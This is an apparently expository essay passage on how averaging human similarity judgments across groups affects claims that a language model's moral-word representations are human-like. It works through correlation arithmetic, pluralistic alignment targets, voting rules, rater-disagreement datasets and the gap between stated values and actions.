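Suppose that two groups' similarity matrices, a and b, contain no noise and correlate at r. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the values in each matrix have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The equal average of the two is (a + b)/2. Its variance is (1 + 1 + 2r)/4, or (1 + r)/2, and its covariance with either group is also (1 + r)/2. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between each group and the average:

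√((1 + r)/2)

If the two groups' judgments correlate at 0.2, each group's judgments correlate with the average at √0.6, or about 0.77. A model that matched one group exactly would therefore score 0.77 against the average, while a model that matched the average would score 1, even though the average matches neither group's judgments.

Most samples are not evenly split. If the majority's share is w, the pooled average is wa + (1 − w)b, and its variance is

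V = w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r

The pooled average then correlates with the two groups at

- (w + (1 − w)r)/√V for the majority
- (1 − w + wr)/√V for the minority

With an 80:20 split and r = 0.2, V is 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.064 = 0.744, and its square root is 0.863. The average's correlation is 0.84/0.863 = 0.97 with the majority and 0.36/0.863 = 0.42 with the minority. The table shows the same calculation for groups that are more alike.

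| Correlation between the groups | Each group with an equal average | Majority with an 80:20 average | Minority with an 80:20 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

At 0.9 the problem nearly disappears, because an average of two similar matrices resembles both. The effect of averaging therefore depends on how much the groups really differ and how small the minority is.

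A group's influence on the average also depends on how its members use the rating scale. If the minority's ratings in the first row were spread twice as widely as the majority's, the minority would count for a third of the average instead of a fifth, and its correlation with the average would rise from 0.42 to 0.58. A group that avoids the ends of the scale, as Korean speakers may have done when they rated emotion words, loses influence. Standardising each group's matrix before averaging removes this effect.

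The same arithmetic applies to individuals. If n people's matrices all correlate with each other at r, each correlates with their average at

√((1 + (n − 1)r)/n)

If the ratings of any two people in a sample of 100 correlate at 0.2, each person's ratings correlate at only 0.46 with the sample average, even though that average includes their own ratings. Yet the averages of two such samples would correlate at 0.96. A pooled average can therefore be highly reliable and still describe almost everyone in the sample poorly.

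Averaging can also create structure that is missing from individuals' ratings. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* warns that MDS will probably fit averaged similarity ratings well even if it fits no individual's ratings. It suggests that this happens because averaging makes the data more symmetrical. The same problem may affect the value maps that Coelho and colleagues drew from averages, since many participants' own maps fitted Schwartz's circle no better than chance.

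### A fair bonus

People can take "fair" to mean equal shares or shares in proportion to contribution. In an invented example, one group rates the similarity of fairness and equality at 90 and of fairness and merit at 30, and another group of the same size gives the opposite ratings. Both averages are 60. The averages could be the same if everyone thought fairness was moderately close to both ideas, so a researcher who saw only the averages could not tell whether people disagreed.

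Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to divide a £900 bonus fairly among three people who did 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the work.

| Reading of "fair" | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | £300 | £300 | £300 |
| Shares by contribution | £540 | £270 | £90 |
| Halfway between the two | £420 | £285 | £195 |

The halfway division follows neither rule, and people who hold either view could object to it. If 80% of the population favoured equality and 20% favoured merit, the pooled similarities would be 78 for equality and 42 for merit. An assistant that relied on these figures would probably pay everyone £300, even when the manager belongs to the minority and meant something else. If it had information about the disagreement, it could ask the manager which division they meant.

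Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to respond to disagreements like this one:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. It would describe both divisions.
- A steerable model follows whichever perspective someone specifies. If the company's policy is to reward contribution, it would pay £540, £270 and £90.
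- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. It would choose equal shares in about 80 per cent of runs.

The distributional approach suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it doesn't suit decisions about bonuses, because the outcome would depend on a random draw. Sorensen and colleagues accept that each kind of pluralism suits different uses and that one model may be unable to achieve all three kinds. A human reference for moral words should therefore fit the purpose of the comparison.

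### Six possible targets

Two invented models show how much the choice of target matters. The sample is split 80:20 between two groups whose matrices correlate at 0.2. The majority model reproduces the majority's matrix exactly, and the compromise model reproduces the equal average of both groups' matrices.

**The pooled average** is the easiest target to obtain. It cancels much of the noise in individual answers, counts every participant equally, and works even when each person judges only a few pairs. But each group's weight depends on who signed up for the study. If conservatives make up 40 per cent of a country and 20 per cent of an online sample, the average gives them half their proper weight unless the researchers correct for it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that aligning models with average preferences, which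 people often describe as democratic, erases legitimate differences between groups.

**A model's users** are a sensible comparison group if the aim is for the model to interpret their words correctly. But people whose words it misinterprets may stop using it. The remaining users' judgments would then match the model's better, so its score would rise even if the model hadn't improved.

**The people affected** include many who never use the model, such as the three people waiting for their bonus. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from this "stakeholder population" in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They suggest choosing a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting stakeholders elect or appoint representatives. Small children would need others to speak for them. The main difficulty is deciding who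 counts as affected, and whether people affected more should have more weight.

Researchers can score a model against **each group separately** and report those scores without combining them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example of what this can reveal. Two groups of equal size choose between options A and B, and 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages predicts the overall 50:50 split exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. However, separate scores don't determine which of two models is better, and someone still has to choose the groups. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that dividing people more finely leaves fewer in each group, so chance differences can look like real ones.

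Scoring a model by how well it matches its **worst-matched group** gives a single score while protecting minorities. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF, a training method that learns separate models of what different groups want, among the alternatives to a single aggregate preference. The worst-matched group may be the one with the noisiest data, so researchers would need to correct for reliability first. If they divide people into small enough groups, the score will depend on one careless participant.

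**The whole distribution of answers** is the most demanding target. The researcher needs a matrix from each person and from each of many runs of the model, to check whether the runs differ from one another as people do. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) takes this approach to values, using data on how people's answers to each question are distributed. It says that few other papers try to align a model's output distribution with human values. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model that matched this distribution would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless its developers first excluded unreasonable answers.

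One way to compare two distributions is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one would have to move, and how far, to match the other. If the distance between two matrices is 1 minus their correlation, the majority model is off by 0.8 for 20 per cent of people, which gives a mismatch of 0.16. The compromise model is off by 0.23 for everyone. The table also uses assumed majority shares of 90 per cent among users and 50 per cent among the people affected.

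| Target | Majority model | Compromise model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average of the sample | 0.97 | 0.90 | Majority |
| Users, 90:10 average | 0.99 | 0.84 | Majority |
| People affected, 50:50 average | 0.77 | 1.00 | Compromise |
| Each group separately | 1.00 and 0.20 | 0.77 and 0.77 | Undecided |
| Worst-matched group | 0.20 | 0.77 | Compromise |
| Whole distribution (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.23 | Majority |

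Every row has the same models and the same people, so a claim that one model is more human-like than another is incomplete without the target of the comparison.

A third model, which produced the majority's matrix in 80 per cent of runs and the minority's in the rest, would have a mismatch of 0. But if a researcher averaged its runs before comparing them with people, the model would look identical to one that gave the pooled average every time, because averaging a model's answers hides as much as averaging people's answers.

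Sorensen and colleagues also describe a family of formulas that lie between the average and the worst case. Applied here, with u for how well the model matches each person, the score is

(mean of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

The number α represents how strongly the researcher objects to inequality. At α = 0 the score is the ordinary mean, which is 0.84 for the majority model and 0.77 for the compromise model. At α = 1 it is the geometric mean, which is 0.72 for the majority model and still 0.77 for the compromise model. As α grows without limit, the score approaches that of the worst-matched person. The compromise model scores higher once α exceeds about 0.64, but no measurement of people's similarity judgments could show whether α should be above or below that value. Using the formula also requires the large assumption that a correlation measures how well the model serves someone.

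### Lessons from voting

Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and work in the field since the 1950s has shown that combining opinions is never neutral. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. If the options were moral words, the voters could be 23 people ranking three words by how similar they are to "loyalty".

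| People | Closest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | authority | honesty | care |
| 4 | authority | care | honesty |
| 9 | honesty | care | authority |
| 4 | care | authority | honesty |
| 2 | care | honesty | authority |

Three reasonable voting rules each rank a different word first. The Borda count gives a word two points for each first place and one for each second place, which puts care first with 25 points, ahead of honesty (24) and authority (20). Instant runoff eliminates care, which has the fewest first places, and authority then beats honesty by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs puts honesty first.

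The example matters for tasks in which people choose which of two words is closer to a third. By majority vote, authority is closer to loyalty than honesty is, honesty is closer to loyalty than care is, and care is closer to loyalty than authority is. No similarity matrix can satisfy all three. Each of the 23 people is consistent, so the contradiction comes entirely from combining their answers. A researcher who kept only the majority's choice for each question could therefore be looking for an arrangement that doesn't exist.

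Conitzer and colleagues use another example to compare the mean and the median. If three people rate something 3, 6 and 6, the mean is 5 and the median is 6. The first person can lower the mean to 4 by exaggerating and answering 0, but the median stays at 6. When groups disagree, however, the median can leave a minority with no influence. In the 80:20 example, if everyone within a group gave the same answers, the median for every pair would be the majority's answer.

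Averaging preferences gives minorities some influence, but less than their share. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a proposal to settle self-driving cars' moral dilemmas by representing each person's preferences as a list of weights and averaging the lists. In their simplified model with two groups, the minority gets its way in a smaller fraction of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups diverge. For an 80:20 split, their geometry implies that the minority gets its way in 19.7 per cent of disputed cases when the two groups' lists correlate at 0.9, 16.7 per cent at 0.2, and 11.6 per cent at −0.5. This result concerns preferences, but it has the same cause as the minority's lower correlation with the pooled similarity matrix.

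Developers already combine opinions when they train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of responses, and a program learns from their choices to score new responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under ideal conditions the standard method ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would, favouring answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. If this carries over to similarity questions, a trained model would drift towards compromise answers and could score well against a pooled average without representing any group. Murthy and colleagues' finding of lower diversity in models with extra alignment training is consistent with this, though it has other possible explanations.

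The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates, as are comparisons of similarity matrices. A list of six words that includes loyalty has 15 pairs, five of which involve loyalty. If a researcher adds allegiance, fidelity, devotion and faithfulness, 35 of the 45 pairs involve loyalty or a near-synonym, and the correlation mostly measures agreement about that one idea. Dividing people into groups raises the same issue. Wu and Bodhwani note that if every perspective has equal weight, splitting one into two increases its influence even though nobody's views have changed.

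Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether a divided population needs a single answer. Friends who disagree about a restaurant can go to different ones, and communities could likewise have separate AI systems. Similarly, a researcher could compare a model with a British matrix for British users and a Brazilian one for Brazilian users. But a government that wants one system for all its citizens can't do this, and systems built for different groups might conflict.

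### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Researchers can postpone choosing which people to compare a model with if they keep each person's answers. Those who train software to recognise abusive comments have the most experience with this, because raters often disagree about what counts as abuse and developers traditionally kept only the majority's label.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) describes more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, about 1,900 per conversation. The dataset includes details such as the raters' gender and, in one part, their age and ethnicity. The paper lists the small number of conversations as a limitation and leaves open how many raters each conversation needs. A short list of words covers the main moral vocabulary, so researchers building a similar dataset for moral words could spend most of their budget on recruiting more people.

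The system in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) learns from individual raters' answers to predict how each rater would label a new comment. The user chooses a jury, for example six men and six women, and the system combines the predicted votes of raters who fit that description. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset implied, and the system's decision changed for 14 per cent of comments. The system also predicted individual jurors' ratings better than a standard model did, with an average error of 0.62 instead of 1.05.

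The same approach could produce a similarity matrix for any mix of people. A researcher could check how well a model matches a jury of nurses, or of Brazilians over 60, without running a new study. However, predictions for a group with few members would depend heavily on how the system generalises from everyone else. The approach also gives power to whoever chooses the jury. Gordon and colleagues argue that it at least makes that choice visible, whereas a majority vote hides it.

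Only some disagreement between raters is worth keeping. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that better study design could resolve from disagreement that comes from who the raters are. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings, so noise can't explain all of it. According to *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), people also disagree in tasks that researchers usually treat as objective, including judgments of similarity in meaning. For moral words, repeating questions would help researchers decide which differences to keep.

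These choices can affect the finished model as well as its score. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) varied who gave the feedback, the rating scale and how disagreements were combined, and reports that these changes affected the results of alignment.

### Do people agree enough for an average to work?

Most of the available comparisons suggest that real groups are much more alike than the correlation of 0.2 assumed above. English and Korean speakers' similarity matrices for emotion words correlated at 0.72. At that value, an 80:20 average would correlate with the minority at 0.81. If correcting for noise raised the correlation between the groups to 0.85, the average would correlate with the minority at 0.90. British and American voters on the left and right also ranked the severity of concrete wrongs almost identically,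 although that study did not measure similarity.

This is a good argument for not assuming large differences. It would be decisive if groups' matrices for moral words correlated at 0.9 or more, but nobody seems to have measured those correlations. Emotion words may also be a poor guide to moral ones.

A high overall correlation can also hide strong disagreement about a few pairs of words. If each group's similarity ratings are standardised and the correlation between the groups is r, the average squared difference between their ratings is 2 − 2r, which is 0.2 when r is 0.9. The groups could agree perfectly on 95 per cent of the pairs and differ by two standard deviations on the other 5 per cent, which is 39 of the 780 pairs in a list of 40 words. If those 39 include fairness and equality, or authority and harm, they may cause most of the misunderstandings that matter. Researchers can guard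 against this by reporting the pairs on which the groups differ most, after checking that the differences recur in a second sample.

Individual differences weaken the argument further. Two countries' average judgments could correlate at 0.95 while the judgments of two people from the same country correlate at only 0.2. Pooling the countries would then do little harm, but neither the pooled average nor either country's average would describe most individuals. To understand a particular user, a model would have to learn from that user's own answers.

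### Does word similarity affect what a model does?

A model might arrange moral words as people do and still behave badly. Research on bias in word embeddings gives some support to this objection. Researchers had measured bias by the distance between embeddings, such as those of words for women and for certain jobs, and had assumed that this measure would predict bias in applications. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested the assumption in English and Spanish and did not find the expected relation.

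The later paper *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reanalysed that study after making sure that both measures concerned the same bias. Distances between embeddings then predicted a program's bias moderately to strongly when it worked out whom a pronoun referred to, but hardly at all when it detected hate speech. Even with embeddings that had no measured bias, the pronoun program's accuracy differed by about 0.1 between groups. Similarity can therefore predict behaviour in tasks that rely on the same associations, but researchers have to test each task.

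Models' choices don't always match the values they state, either. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 situations, such as health in Nigeria, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that opposed it. On average, GPT-4o-mini's actions matched its statements best, scoring 0.56 out of a possible 1, and GPT-3.5's matched worst, at 0.18. These scores make the gap look larger than it was. GPT-4o-mini's action contradicted its statement in only 15 per cent of cases, and its score was probably low because the measure depends on the less common cases in which a model rejected a value.

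*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between values and actions in 4,941 scenarios, even when models reasoned explicitly before acting. Checking and rewriting the final dialogue closed the gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning did. Both studies concern endorsement, so they don't show that similarity judgments predict actions equally poorly. But if stated values don't reliably predict actions, similarities between words are unlikely to be enough on their own, because they are further removed from any decision.

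The best evidence that similarity matters comes from *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023). Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths gave each simple learning program a fixed table of similarities between 50 actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, a program chose one of ten actions and received a reward based on people's moral ratings of that action. Programs learned faster, and chose fewer immoral actions while learning, when their tables correlated more closely with people's similarity judgments.

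The reason is that a learner applies a person's score for one action to similar actions. In the simplest version of the model, with one past action, the learner predicts a new action's value by multiplying the past action's value by the similarity between the two. If a person scores stealing sweets at −1 and the learner rates its similarity to stealing money at 0.8, it predicts −0.8 for stealing money and avoids it. With a similarity of 0.1, it predicts only −0.1 and may have to steal the money to learn the person's actual score.

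This also gives a reason to care whose similarities a model has. Suppose a manager objects that splitting a bonus equally was unfair to the person who did most of the work. An assistant that uses the majority's similarities, which place fairness close to equality, may treat the complaint as an exception and split the next bonus equally too. Wynn and colleagues did not test this case, and they used descriptions of actions instead of single words. Their experiments support their claim that human-like similarities are "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning values safely, but not a stronger one.

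Tests of behaviour can also miss differences between models. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models' decisions in organisations and found that in one area, models that reached their decisions in very different ways were about equally accurate. A model that always pays equal shares and one that pays by contribution will make the same decisions as long as everyone does the same amount of work. Comparing the models' similarity matrices might reveal the difference before a case arises in which it matters.

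### What people think and what is right

Even a perfect record of what people think would not show what is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes this argument about the Moral Machine, a website that collected more than 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Preferences are facts about people, and adding them up doesn't by itself show what anyone ought to do. People may also answer from prejudice instead of values such as equality and justice.

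*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) takes the criticism further, arguing that even coherent, locally legitimate preferences often harm society. It agrees with pluralists that training on a single aggregate preference is inadequate, but argues that negotiation between stakeholders can't be relied on to solve the problem, because some stakeholders may hold values below any acceptable minimum and the negotiation could end up endorsing those values. On this view, choosing a better group of people to compare a model with can't replace moral argument.

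The objection is strong against using endorsement data to decide how a model should act, but weaker against using similarity judgments, because how people use a word is good evidence of what it means to them. If a community understands honour as something close to revenge, a model has to reflect that meaning to interpret what its members say, but it doesn't have to help anyone take revenge.

The distinction is harder to maintain for words like "fair", because people who disagree about what is fair are often arguing about what people deserve. A model that divides a bonus according to one group's reading favors that group's view of what people deserve, even if its developers meant only to describe how people use the word. Choosing whether to judge a model against a pooled average or against the worst-matched group is also a moral decision, because it determines how poorly the model may match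 a few people's judgments in order to match many others' slightly better.
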